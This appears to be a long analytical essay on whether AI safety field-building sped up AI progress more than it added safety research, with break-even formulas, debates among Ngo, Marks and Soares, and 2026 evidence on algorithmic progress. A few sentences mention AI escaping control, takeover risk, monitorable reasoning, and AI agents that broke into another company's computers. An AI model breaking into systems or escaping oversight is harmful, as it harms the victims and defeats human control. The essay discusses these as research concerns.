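Companies need models that follow instructions, so they quickly adopt any safety technique that helps with this. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice across the industry. Most of this later work would presumably have happened without further effort from the advocates, so they should not get credit for it. The speed-up from RLHF should be discounted in the same way.

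University research is harder to assess. Academics were studying why image classifiers fail on slightly altered pictures before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants, and this robustness research is plainly relevant to safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that academia contributes about as much as effective altruists do, even after heavily discounting loosely related work. Its own guess for academic funding from outside effective altruism is much lower, about $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. Most of the university groups that work directly on advanced AI, including Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, depended on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy even provided a quarter of the money for the American National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme in 2023 and 2024.

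A simple calculation shows how much the early start may have been worth. Suppose nobody had built the field before ChatGPT, and the world had only 30 safety researchers at the end of 2022, as it did in 2015. The number would have had to grow 2.7-fold every year to reach 600 by the end of 2025. At the historical rate of 35% a year, it would have reached about 74.

The outcome would have been somewhere between these figures, and probably well above 74, because money and alarm would have arrived suddenly and thousands of machine learning graduates would have been available. The graduates would still have needed experienced supervisors and some idea of which problems to work on. ChatGPT would also have come later without the advocates, which would have given the newcomers some extra time, but they would still have been starting almost from nothing when the systems became impressive.

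### Marks's list and Ngo's answer

In August 2026, Marks objected that Ngo's history of alignment research seemed to assume, without checking, that the work's benefits were close to zero. Marks wrote that many people talk as if AI safety were in the worst possible state, and he listed three ways it could have been worse.

- AI systems as capable as today's could do a great deal of damage, but they mostly refrain, and safeguards also help. Marks allowed that they do sometimes cause moderate damage.
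- Today's models write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read and monitor. They might have done all their reasoning in a form no one could follow.
- Models might have been useful only for tasks with a checkable result, such as increasing the money in a bank account. In fact they can also gather information, help to investigate other models' behaviour and assist with alignment training.

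Ngo agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but he thought most of them were luck. He was wary of concluding that a strategy was good because events had turned out well. Marks replied that there had been plenty of luck and that it was important to separate it from the effects of safety work, but he did not try to do so for his three examples.

Marks had already suggested that all three probably owe a lot to companies building AI out of language models, which learn from human writing. He added that many people think the models behave well mainly because training selects one of the characters they have learned to imitate. If so, the safety field deserves credit mostly to the extent that it steered the industry towards language models. Some of its members, including Amodei and Irving, did push that way, and some argued that language models were a safer route than agents trained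 by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. But that push was also the largest source of speed-up, so a defender who credits the field with this benefit also has to count the lost time.

Safety work deserves more credit for training models to refuse harmful requests than for chain-of-thought reasoning. People worried about AI risk did much of the early research on refusals, while companies took up chain-of-thought reasoning because it made models more capable.

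Marks and Ngo also disagree about how much a partial success is worth. Marks hopes that each generation of AI will help people make the next one safe, so he thinks even a slight improvement in today's models matters. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably tell how close an AI is to escaping control, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed. In his view, the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence of the value of the safety capacity that produced it.

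### Governments

Of these gains, policy attention is the one governments might most easily have supplied themselves. The sceptic in the 2026 argument pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous AI familiar decades ago, and suggested that world leaders would have started talking about it once chatbots became impressive. That is plausible for speeches but less so for expertise, since by 2015 the films had been out for more than thirty years and there were still only about thirty safety researchers.

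The British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce on 24 April 2023, six weeks after the release of GPT-4. It said the taskforce would help the country build and adopt safe AI, which suggests that commercial ambition mattered at least as much as fear. Later that year the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which had about 75 staff in the 2025 headcount. Irving left Google DeepMind to lead its research. Britain would very likely have set up some institute without the advocates, but that institute would have had trouble finding people who knew how to test advanced models for loss of control. The institute, usually called UK AISI, says its fund for alignment research has £27 million and drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions.

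Christiano became head of AI safety at the American counterpart, which the government set up in 2023. That institute had only ten staff in the headcount. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Safety capacity inside a government lasts only as long as ministers and officials want it. Without the field's influence, a government can also choose different priorities. The sceptic noted that Australian officials, who were planning their own institute, talked mostly about faked pornography and lost jobs.

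California is an easier case to trace. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, has a lobbying arm that co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

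The advocates don't deserve all the credit for this. Encode, which co-sponsored both bills, began as a youth campaign against biased algorithms, and California would probably have passed some AI law anyway. But SB 53 requires companies to publish a kind of document that ARC Evals had devised only two years earlier. Without ARC Evals, legislators would have had to design that requirement themselves or leave it out.

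## How many added safety researchers make up for a lost year?

If AGI arrives a year early, a safety field of 1,000 people loses 1,000 person-years of work. Extra recruits can make up for this, each adding one person-year for every year left before AGI. The number of recruits needed to replace all the lost work is the simplest way to compare the people the early field brought in with the time it may have lost by speeding up AI.

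Suppose R people work on AI safety, AGI is N years away, and some action brings it m years closer. Without the action, the field would do R × N person-years of work before AGI. With the action and k extra researchers, it does (R + k) × (N − m). The two totals are equal when

k = R × m / (N − m)

With 1,000 researchers, ten years left and a one-year speed-up, k is 1,000 divided by 9, or about 111. Adding 111 researchers gives 1,111 people, who do in nine years about the same 10,000 person-years of work that 1,000 people would have done in ten. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

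| Researchers | Years left | Speed-up | Added researchers to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 year | 111 |
| 300 | 10 | 1 year | 33 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 year | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 year | 500 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 year | 53 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 month | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 years | 250 |

With ten years left, making up for a one-year speed-up takes new researchers equal to a ninth of the field, whatever its size. The number of years left matters more. When AGI is three years away, a field of 1,000 needs 500 recruits to make up for a lost year, because each has only two years to work. A rate of 50 researchers per lost month would be right for that field only if AGI were 21 months away.

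The break-even number of 111 assumes that the recruits would not otherwise have worked on safety. If the advocates only brought them in sooner, each one adds the years between when they joined and when they would have joined anyway, and the break-even number becomes R × m divided by those years. For recruits who would have joined three years later, it rises from 111 to 333.

Even so, this way of counting is kind to the early field. About 1,100 people now work on AI safety. Suppose AGI is nine years away and would have been ten years away without the advocates. A field of 990 people would have done as much work in those ten years as the actual field will do in nine, so the advocates break even if they account for 110 of the 1,100. A critic could grant them that many and still think they did harm, on the ground that person-years are the wrong thing to count. (The formula also treats an early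 year and a late one as equal, which is doubtful.)

### Work that more people cannot hurry

Some tasks take a certain amount of calendar time no matter how many people work on them, and Nate Soares of MIRI thinks alignment includes many such tasks. In 2022 he used this idea of serial time to argue against a claim he often heard from researchers, that their work did good on balance because it advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities. He thought most such work did harm.

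He offered a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each. Each step in a chunk depends on the one before, so a hundred people would take as long to finish a chunk as one person would.

If AGI is 26 years away, a field of 39 people can finish all the work in time. If it is 25 years away, the field needs 40, so one added researcher makes up for the first lost year, roughly as the formula predicts. By the formula, two more people would make up for the next lost year. In Soares's model, no number of people would be enough, because each long chunk of work takes 25 years and only 24 would be left.

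Research that advances alignment far more than capabilities can therefore still do harm. A project might complete all 900 person-years of the divisible work, nine-tenths of the whole job, while bringing AGI forward from 26 years away to 24. A field of 40 people would lose two years, or 80 person-years, so the project would gain about eleven times as much work as the field lost. But AGI would arrive before any of the four long chunks was finished.

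Soares's rule of thumb is that research is easier to divide among people the closer it stays to observing existing systems. A large team could study a strange AI's behaviour much as an army of psychologists might. Theory is harder to divide, and he cites Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to spend years alone reworking the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often settle on slightly wrong concepts, and that it takes a new generation, trained in those concepts, to replace them. If alignment has to go through that three times, a five-year crash programme won't be enough. For this reason he was less worried about abstract research on the nature of agents, even if it might advance capabilities, than about most of the work at AI companies.

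In this model, a two-year speed-up is fatal only if AGI was otherwise between 25 and 27 years away. If it was 40 years away, losing two years leaves 38, which is enough. If it was 15 years away, nobody could have finished the long chunks anyway. If the date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 40 years, the chance that it falls in the two-year window is 5%. Soares partly anticipates this. He expects AGI sooner than "decades" would suggest, but he also expects that if things go well, it will be because there was more time. Someone who plans only for those futures will give the window more weight. Real alignment work would also contain many tasks of different lengths, so each lost month would put a few more of them out of reach, and the harm would grow gradually instead of all at once as in the model.

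Commenters pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and that engineering work is much easier to divide among many people, as rapid technical progress during wartime shows. A defender answered that engineers can join in large numbers only after someone has worked out what to build, and that alignment has not reached that stage. Canary Institute's *Industrializing a small field* (2026) takes the Manhattan Project as a model for quickly turning AI safety from a community into an industry. The same answer applies there, because physicists had discovered nuclear fission before that project began.

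Building AGI might also require serial work. If it does, one commenter noted, safety researchers who help with the divisible parts of capabilities work barely bring AGI closer, because the date depends on the serial parts, which nobody can speed up. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks AGI needs little serial work. The growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3, which came largely from adding computing power, gives some support to that view.

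A more radical possibility is that AI could shorten the serial time that alignment research takes. *Some claims I've been repeating in conversation a bunch*, a forum post, describes AI systems producing as much alignment research in one year as people would produce in more than a hundred serial years without them. Systems as good as the best human researchers, but running a hundred times faster, would be enough. At that speed, 25 years of serial research would take three months. If this works, a lost year beforehand matters much less. But it requires AI that people can trust with alignment research before they have solved alignment, and faster thinking does not speed up experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

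### Do alignment researchers stack?

Soares returned to the subject in 2023, claiming that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He saw each new person with a promising idea go off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes did not help each other, and later theorists such as John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy sped up neither. Assistants and organisational support might double the speed of one leader. Soares had tried several ways of getting people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed. He did not think anyone was doing anything wrong, since new sciences often grow like this.

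In his crudest version, every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of work. A field with fifty leaders would then take as long as a field with one, and no number of recruits could make up for a lost year.

Soares acknowledges that real approaches would take different lengths of time, but he expects this to help only a little. One reader replied that if each approach takes a random time averaging 30 years, with no minimum, then ten leaders working separately should see their first success after three years on average, the same as if their work added together perfectly. Another thought that making many independent bets does help, but that each still needs some minimum time.

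Suppose every approach takes at least ten years, plus a random extra time that averages twenty years and has the same chance of ending each month, however long it has already lasted. If n leaders each pursue an independent approach, the first success comes after 10 + 20/n years on average.

| Leaders | Average wait for the first success | Extra leaders to save a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 years | 2 |
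| 10 | 12 years | 10 |
| 15 | 11 years 4 months | 45 |
| 20 | 11 years | no number is enough |

The figures are invented, but they show why intelligent people disagree about stacking. A field with few leaders can make up a lost year by adding a few more, but a field with many has already shortened the part of the wait that depends on luck, so only the minimum wait is left. The calculation assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently and that at least some can succeed. If they all share a mistaken assumption, extra leaders help much less.

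Researchers in different programmes can still help each other, because those who start later can read about earlier dead ends and avoid them. One commenter thought researchers' work failed to add up partly because of culture, since LessWrong rewards people for inventing their own frameworks while academic journals force them to build on other people's. He thought alignment researchers could have understood agents several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. If he is right, better research habits could save time that can't be saved by adding researchers.

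The historical evidence is inconclusive. One commenter thought brilliant people had been very successful when they worked together on one problem, but someone replied that he was remembering only the successes. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project also concentrated talent, and it failed. Another commenter, who agreed with Soares, thought demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature and knew of no case in which anyone had sped one up. He estimated that alignment was 10 to 15 years old.

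No large software project scales perfectly either, so some of this applies to capabilities work. And Soares was talking about people who set the direction of research, a small minority of the 600 or so in the technical field. Most of the others test models or run experiments in teams, where an extra person clearly helps.

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd accepted that serial time might be short and concluded that the field should therefore try more plans at once, chosen so that they would not all fail for the same reason. Kidd directs MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. He thought the field was short of research leads, because programmers are easier to hire and train. Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't find or train enough research managers. When one new lead joined MIRI, which had frozen hiring for a long time,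 his team took on five people immediately.

If a normal team has six people, including its lead, the 111 recruits who make up for a lost year would include about 18 leads and 93 others. Without the leads, the others would make up for much less than a year, so there is reason to be cautious about headcounts that treat all safety researchers as equal.

### Crowding

Even people who can work side by side duplicate each other's efforts and compete for the same mentors and computers. A standard way to describe this is to say that a field's yearly output grows in proportion to R raised to a power b. If b is 1, doubling the field doubles its output. If b is 0.5, doubling the field raises output by only 41%. The break-even number becomes

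k = R × [(N / (N − m))^(1/b) − 1]

With 1,000 researchers and ten years left, the number of added researchers needed to make up for a one-year speed-up (k) is 111 when b is 1, 235 when b is 0.5 and 524 when b is 0.25. Nobody seems to have measured b for alignment research. Lowering b from 1 to 0.5 about doubles k, but k could rise far more if some research has to be done in sequence, as Soares argues.

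Diminishing returns can also occur as results accumulate, because researchers solve the easier problems first. This kind does not change k, because the formula compares total work. For example, if every doubling of total work cuts the risk by the same fraction, two histories with equal totals have equal risk.

In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd estimated how large the field ought to be. He assumed that alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, which he put at 90,000 scientists and engineers for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He also assumed that AI would make each safety researcher thirty times as productive and that researchers would have about three years to work at that rate. Dividing 810,000 by 30 and then by 3 gives 9,000 researchers. By the break-even formula, making up for the loss of one of those three years would take another 4,500.

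Buck Shlegeris of Redwood called the estimate a bit too wacky to be informative. He thought that two of the inputs contradicted each other and that Apollo was a strange yardstick. Another forum comment illustrates the problem with Apollo, which took 400,000 workers, whereas Newton worked out the law of universal gravitation alone. Garrett Baker, another commenter, objected that the calculation had no term for serial research and so would always favor more growth. With such a term, he thought, the field might still need many people, but it would give up some growth to attract those best at serial work.

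Growth may also lower the average quality of researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that a larger field would have more impact even if average quality fell, and that funders could keep out weak work by holding grants and training programmes to high standards. A critic replied that people funders turned away would start working against the selection process, making it harder to tell who was good. Because k is measured in researchers of the field's present average quality, it would take 222 newcomers to make up for a lost year if they were half as productive.

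### Buying time

The same formula also measures what someone achieves by delaying AGI. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that more people should work on such delays. They had previously urged technically minded people to work on alignment, but had changed their minds. They estimated that 80% of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly, and wanted only 50% to do so. The others would "buy time", for example by building tests that might lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, using experiments to make abstract worries concrete, or talking to people at AI companies.

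Their main reason was that a year's delay gives everyone in the field an extra year. They also thought talent for alignment research was very unevenly spread, so that the best researchers might be 50 to 100 times as productive as the median. A median researcher who helps delay AI gives these top researchers more time to work. They roughly calculated that each hour a researcher spent on delaying AI would add between 1.5 and 5 hours of research.

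Uneven talent also increases the number of median recruits needed to make up for a lost year. Suppose 10 of 1,000 researchers are each worth 100 median ones. The field then does as much each year as 1,990 median researchers, so making up for a lost year out of ten takes 221 median recruits, about twice the 111 needed when talent is even. If the recruits include exceptional people in the same proportion as the field, 111 are still enough.

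A commenter compared two options for someone with n years left to work, who can either do n years of average research or delay AGI by m years for p researchers. By the commenter's rule, the delay is worth more when m × p exceeds n. With 1,000 researchers and ten years left, a delay of just under four days equals ten years of one average person's research. Christiano estimates that his own work sped up AI by a few days. By the same rule, that speedup could be counted as a loss of about ten years of one safety researcher's work at today's field size.

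Linch, another commenter, found this intuitive but also had an intuition against it. Linch reasoned that with about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people advancing capabilities, buying time should be about a hundred times less efficient than safety research, so only someone a hundred times better at it should do it. One reply estimated that only 30 of the alignment researchers and 3,000 of the capabilities people were really advancing their fields, and suggested that the other 270 alignment researchers might be able to influence the 3,000. The commenter who had proposed the rule thought Linch was confused, because a large opposition reduces the chance of success for both kinds of work and so cancels out. In that commenter's view, one of 300 researchers does about 0.3% of the field's work, so a person can match that by delaying AGI by only 0.3% of the time they spend.

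Both of them are right, because one three-hundredth of 30,000 is 100. If progress is proportional to the number of people working on capabilities, a person who wants to slow it by one three-hundredth has to cancel the work of a hundred of them. That sounds impossible for someone arguing with engineers one at a time, but less so for someone who designs a test that several companies adopt. Linch added that companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment technique, whereas a request to stop building goes against their interests and becomes harder to make as more people depend on AI for a living.

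Buying time can also backfire. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Larsen and colleagues, warned that many such efforts shorten timelines, because people who hear how powerful AGI will be often want to help build it. He thought that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped to build AGI faster. He counted buying time among the best things he could do himself, but expected most people who tried it to make matters worse. Larsen and colleagues acknowledged that slowing the more cautious companies might also let a less cautious one overtake them, which Larsen considered the best argument against their proposal.

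### How many capabilities recruits are too many?

Field-building produces some capabilities researchers as well as safety researchers, and each of them brings AGI a little closer. The recruiting ratio is the number of new capabilities researchers per new safety researcher at which the added safety capacity exactly offsets the lost time.

MATS, Kidd's organisation, was one of the first to publish a figure. It argued in May 2023 that one more median scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that have little to do with AGI, and because safety still has more easy problems left. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought a ratio of more than 10 might be acceptable, and another suggested about 20, on the principle that field-building should not worsen the existing balance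 between the two groups. Someone at MATS later raised the figure to about 100 in a comment, but didn't think 10 was crazy.

The same method that gives the break-even formula also gives a recruiting ratio. Let C be the number of capabilities researchers and S the number of safety researchers. Suppose that 1% more capabilities researchers make AI progress a% faster, and that 1% more safety researchers get b% more safety work done each year. One new capabilities researcher then shortens the remaining time, and so reduces the safety work done in it, by a fraction a/C. One new safety researcher increases that work by a fraction b/S. The two effects cancel when the number of new capabilities researchers per new safety researcher is

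(b / a) × (C / S)

The ratio does not depend on the number of years left. If a and b are equal, it is C divided by S, as the principle of not worsening the balance implies. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whom to count. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers the ratio is 10, and with Linch's numbers it is 100. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* puts the totals at plausibly 100,000 and 300, which gives 333. Counting only the roughly 3,000 people at the frontier of capabilities and today's 600 technical safety researchers gives 5.

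The values of a and b matter less. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the recent improvement in language models to scale, so a may be no more than a third. If a is a third and b is a half, the ratio is 1.5 times C / S, or 45 with 30,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field. If so, the acceptable number is rising, because each new capabilities researcher is a smaller addition.

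The actual ratio seems to be far below any of these limits. In a survey of MATS alumni, 78% were doing alignment research at an organisation or independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Including two early alumni who answered late raises the capabilities share to about 4%. The later comment from MATS cites career data showing eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. MATS believes that most of its scholars would have gone into AI anyway, so not all of those in capabilities count against it.

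Ratios like these may worsen with time. Several people on the forum knew graduates of safety programmes who had taken capabilities jobs because they could not find safety ones, and one warned that some people who start in safety later move to capabilities. One participant guessed that university groups produce one capabilities researcher for every twenty safety researchers, but others thought that too optimistic.

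We lack good data on the whole field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of recruiting at Coefficient Giving, argues that a person who persuades one equally talented friend to do safety work for life almost doubles their impact. In 2023 her team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. But the team chose respondents who were doing work it considered valuable, or who seemed likely to do such work. People who read the same essays and went to work on making models larger were much less likely to be included, so the survey shows that recruiting works but not how many safety researchers it added for each person who went into making models larger.

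Averages may also obscure the effect of the most influential people. If there are 30,000 capabilities researchers and ten years left until AGI, the average one brings AGI forward by about three hours. Eight new safety researchers make up for about 29 days. A programme that produces eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher therefore makes up for more time than it loses, unless its average capabilities recruit speeds up AGI as much as 240 ordinary ones.

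Most recruits won't start a frontier company that brings AGI forward by a year, but a few might, and each one who did would cancel out 111 safety researchers. If a programme produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities recruit, it does net harm when more than one in fourteen of its capabilities recruits has that effect. That is very unlikely for today's training programmes. But the early field recruited far fewer people, and a noticeable share of those it reached went on to found, fund or lead the companies now at the frontier of AI.

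## Does it matter when the time is lost?

The break-even formula values a year of safety work the same whenever it happens, but the field had about thirty people in 2015 and more than a thousand in 2025. If someone sped up AI by a year in 2015 and the speed-up lasts, the lost year is the last one before AGI. For example, if AGI arrives in 2034 instead of 2035, the lost work is whatever the much larger field would have done in that final year, rather than a year of thirty people's work.

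That final year is probably worth more per person as well. Safety researchers in 2015 could experiment on programs that played Atari games, while those in 2026 could study agents that had broken into another company's computers. Lessons from a system are more likely to still apply to dangerous systems if it resembles them closely. Near the end, AI systems may also do much of the safety research, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a system without recruiting or training anyone.

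### Does safety effort follow the calendar or the technology?

All of this assumes a calendar model, in which the size of the safety field depends on the date. In a response model, it depends on how capable AI is, because people join the field, donate money and pass laws when they see impressive or alarming systems. A speed-up then brings the safety effort forward too. If ChatGPT comes a year early, so do the donors and government institutes that follow it, and the final year before AGI has as much safety work as it would have had otherwise. The field loses only a year from the quiet period when the speed-up happened.

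The two models give very different results. Suppose the number of technical safety researchers, which grew 35% a year from 30 in 2015 to 600 in 2025, keeps growing at that rate, and AGI would arrive in 2035 without a speed-up. The field would then do about 40,000 person-years of work between 2015 and 2035. The table shows how much of that work a one-year speed-up removes.

| Year of the speed-up | Loss in the calendar model | Loss in the response model |
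|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10,400 person-years | 35 person-years |
| 2021 | 10,400 person-years | 210 person-years |

In the calendar model, a one-year speed-up eliminates about a quarter of all safety work, whenever it happens. In the response model, a one-year speed-up in 2015 eliminates less than a thousandth of it. If nine-tenths of the field responds to progress and only one-tenth follows the calendar, that 2015 speed-up still eliminates about 1,070 person-years of work, thirty times the loss in the pure response model.

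Funding and government action seem to follow the response model. Few donors outside the early field were interested before 2023, and Britain announced its AI taskforce six weeks after GPT-4 came out. The number of researchers has grown more steadily. People in the field put it at about 300 in 2022, which implies growth of 39% a year from 2015 to 2022 and 26% a year from then to 2025. These counts used different methods, so the slowdown may not be real, but they show no surge after ChatGPT. New researchers need mentors, who take years to train, so the response may be delayed.

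The calendar model fits best if the field grows from its own resources, as savings do. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes donors investing their money or spending it on recruiting, researchers training other researchers, and past results helping people choose better projects. It estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035, and a one-year speed-up would leave it with 9–20% fewer resources when AGI arrived.

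Forethought also describes something like the response model. With more time, governments and other donors notice the danger and spend more on reducing it, so the community's own contribution matters less. More time also makes money more useful, since new organisations can't quickly absorb tens of billions of dollars. Forethought therefore advises donors to plan for AI to fully automate AI research around 2035, and experienced researchers to concentrate on earlier dates.

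Two of its staff also estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over and AI research became fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each multiplied their guesses at the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, and ending up with good values. One got 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 for the three dates, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. By these estimates, each year of delay up to 2035 raises the value of the future by about 3–6%, and each year after that lowers it by about 5%, mainly because they expect China to have more influence later. They warned that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They also think that the risk of AI takeover, which these figures leave out, is probably lower if AI comes later. Even so, someone who accepts their figures can't assume that losing a year is always bad.

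### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that someone could later exploit all at once. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the idea in 2008 as a possible danger. Later, some people in the field used it to argue for speeding up AI, reasoning that if companies use up the easy gains now, progress will be slower when AI becomes dangerous.

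Richard Ngo quotes two versions of this argument from Paul Christiano in *What just happened?*. The first concerns agents built from language models (LMs). Christiano thought that neglecting them would leave "dry tinder", because investment would flood in once agents became profitable and quickly pick up all the easy improvements. He concluded that "increased LM investment now will significantly slow down progress later". The second comes from his defence of RLHF. He argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then react abruptly when they learned otherwise. He also thought it much better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

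A company spending $1 billion on a training run can probably find $10 billion for the next one. That would buy ten times the computing power, which equals about a year and a half of growth at the historical rate of 4.4-fold a year. A company already spending $10 billion would need $100 billion to make the same jump, and very few investors could provide that.

The strongest form of the argument comes from a defender replying to Ngo. Everyone agrees, the defender wrote, that working on capabilities now makes AGI come sooner. What matters is how fast AI improves once it is close to being dangerous, since alignment research and politics are much easier when people can see and study such systems. If AI reaches that level earlier, the world has fewer chips, so AI improves more slowly from there.

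A formula of Ryan Greenblatt's gives a rough idea of how much longer. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, it makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Suppose the last stretch, from nearly dangerous AI to AGI, would take twelve months if it began in January 2034. If a speed-up makes it begin a year earlier, and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, researchers start with 40% as much computing power. With the same labour, the last stretch then takes nearly seventeen months, so AGI arrives about seven months sooner instead of twelve. The field loses twelve months before the last stretch and gains nearly five within it. It benefits overall if a month in the last stretch is worth more than about two and a half earlier months. The gain could be larger, because AI systems that do research also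 run on chips. If they did all the research, the last stretch would take about twenty months.

But the whole benefit depends on the world having fewer chips at that point. If early success also persuades investors to build chip factories and data centres a year sooner, the last stretch still takes twelve months, and the field has lost a year without any benefit. The defender conceded that impressive models might attract more hardware investment and weaken the argument, but had not worked out by how much.

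Forethought expects AI to improve more slowly after a late start. This is compatible with the overhang argument, though the two seem to conflict, because Forethought is comparing different possible worlds. If AI is hard to improve, AGI will come late and will also improve slowly afterwards. The overhang argument compares an early and a late start in the same world, where only the number of chips differs.

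### Ngo's objections

Ngo expects by default that, because things take time, doing them earlier lets people do more later. He also thinks Christiano undermined his own case by arguing that AI would gradually contribute more and more to improving AI, in which case an early push should compound.

Ngo also objects that people in the field found reasons to speed up nearly everything that might have held AI back. They argued for faster algorithms, more investment, wider public understanding and better ways of drawing out what models can do. Some safety advocates in Washington worked to get American visas for AI researchers, and others considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because whatever is supposed to slow progress later is always something the field hasn't yet decided to speed up.

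Chip supply was the most plausible limit left, and people connected to the field are now helping to expand that too. Ngo's example is Situational Awareness, an investment fund that put $400 million into breaking a bottleneck in chip production. Its leader, Leopold Aschenbrenner, used to work on OpenAI's alignment team. Leo Gao objected that he did not think of the people there as AI safety people. Another commenter pointed out that the fund's research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at MIRI.

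Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would help to relieve a compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make such an overhang larger, and concluded that Altman had lied about his motives. This shows how easily someone can use the overhang argument to justify work they wanted to do anyway, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

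Finally, Ngo points out that several people who accepted the overhang argument, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility of a software-only singularity. In that scenario, AI systems improve their own software so quickly that capabilities rise sharply without more chips. Ngo does not expect this himself, but he argues that anyone who does can't rely on a shortage of chips to slow AI progress.

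The defender replied that even a software-only singularity would be slower with fewer chips, as Greenblatt's formula implies. Another commenter answered that the early push was "approximately pessimally timed", because AI seems likely to start improving itself while hardware spending is growing fastest. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who disagreed with Ngo about much else, also thought in retrospect that the overhang arguments were bad or half-baked.

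### The evidence from 2026

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, so these models used at most about five times as much. Three years of growth in training compute at the historical rate would have multiplied GPT-4's figure by about 85.

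The 10²⁶ figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) cites in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov pointed out there that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more.

This weakens the overhang argument. Christiano had hoped that expensive training runs would leave little room for sudden growth, but if companies can reach the frontier with runs this small, they can still scale up quickly. Chips still matter, and Kaplan thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, but companies now need it as much for experiments as for the final training run.

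OpenAI's results suggest what a sudden release of stored-up progress might look like. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues that companies should use loss to agree on limits. Loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text, with lower values meaning better predictions, and the paper includes a record of loss for the company's models after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across thirteen models tested on OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

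The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. On this account, when the company solved its problems, it applied two years of research at once and then used the spare computing power in a few quick steps. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at the same time.

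If gw is right, this is an overhang of the kind Christiano warned about, and it is evidence that delays can lead to abrupt progress. It does less to justify the early speed-up, because the overhang built up even after a decade in which people had sped up AI partly to avoid one. The overhang also came from one company's technical trouble while its rivals kept moving. A delay that slowed the whole industry, including chip makers, would leave a smaller backlog.

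AI itself may explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli reports METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration over the past year. He argues that the true share is under half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

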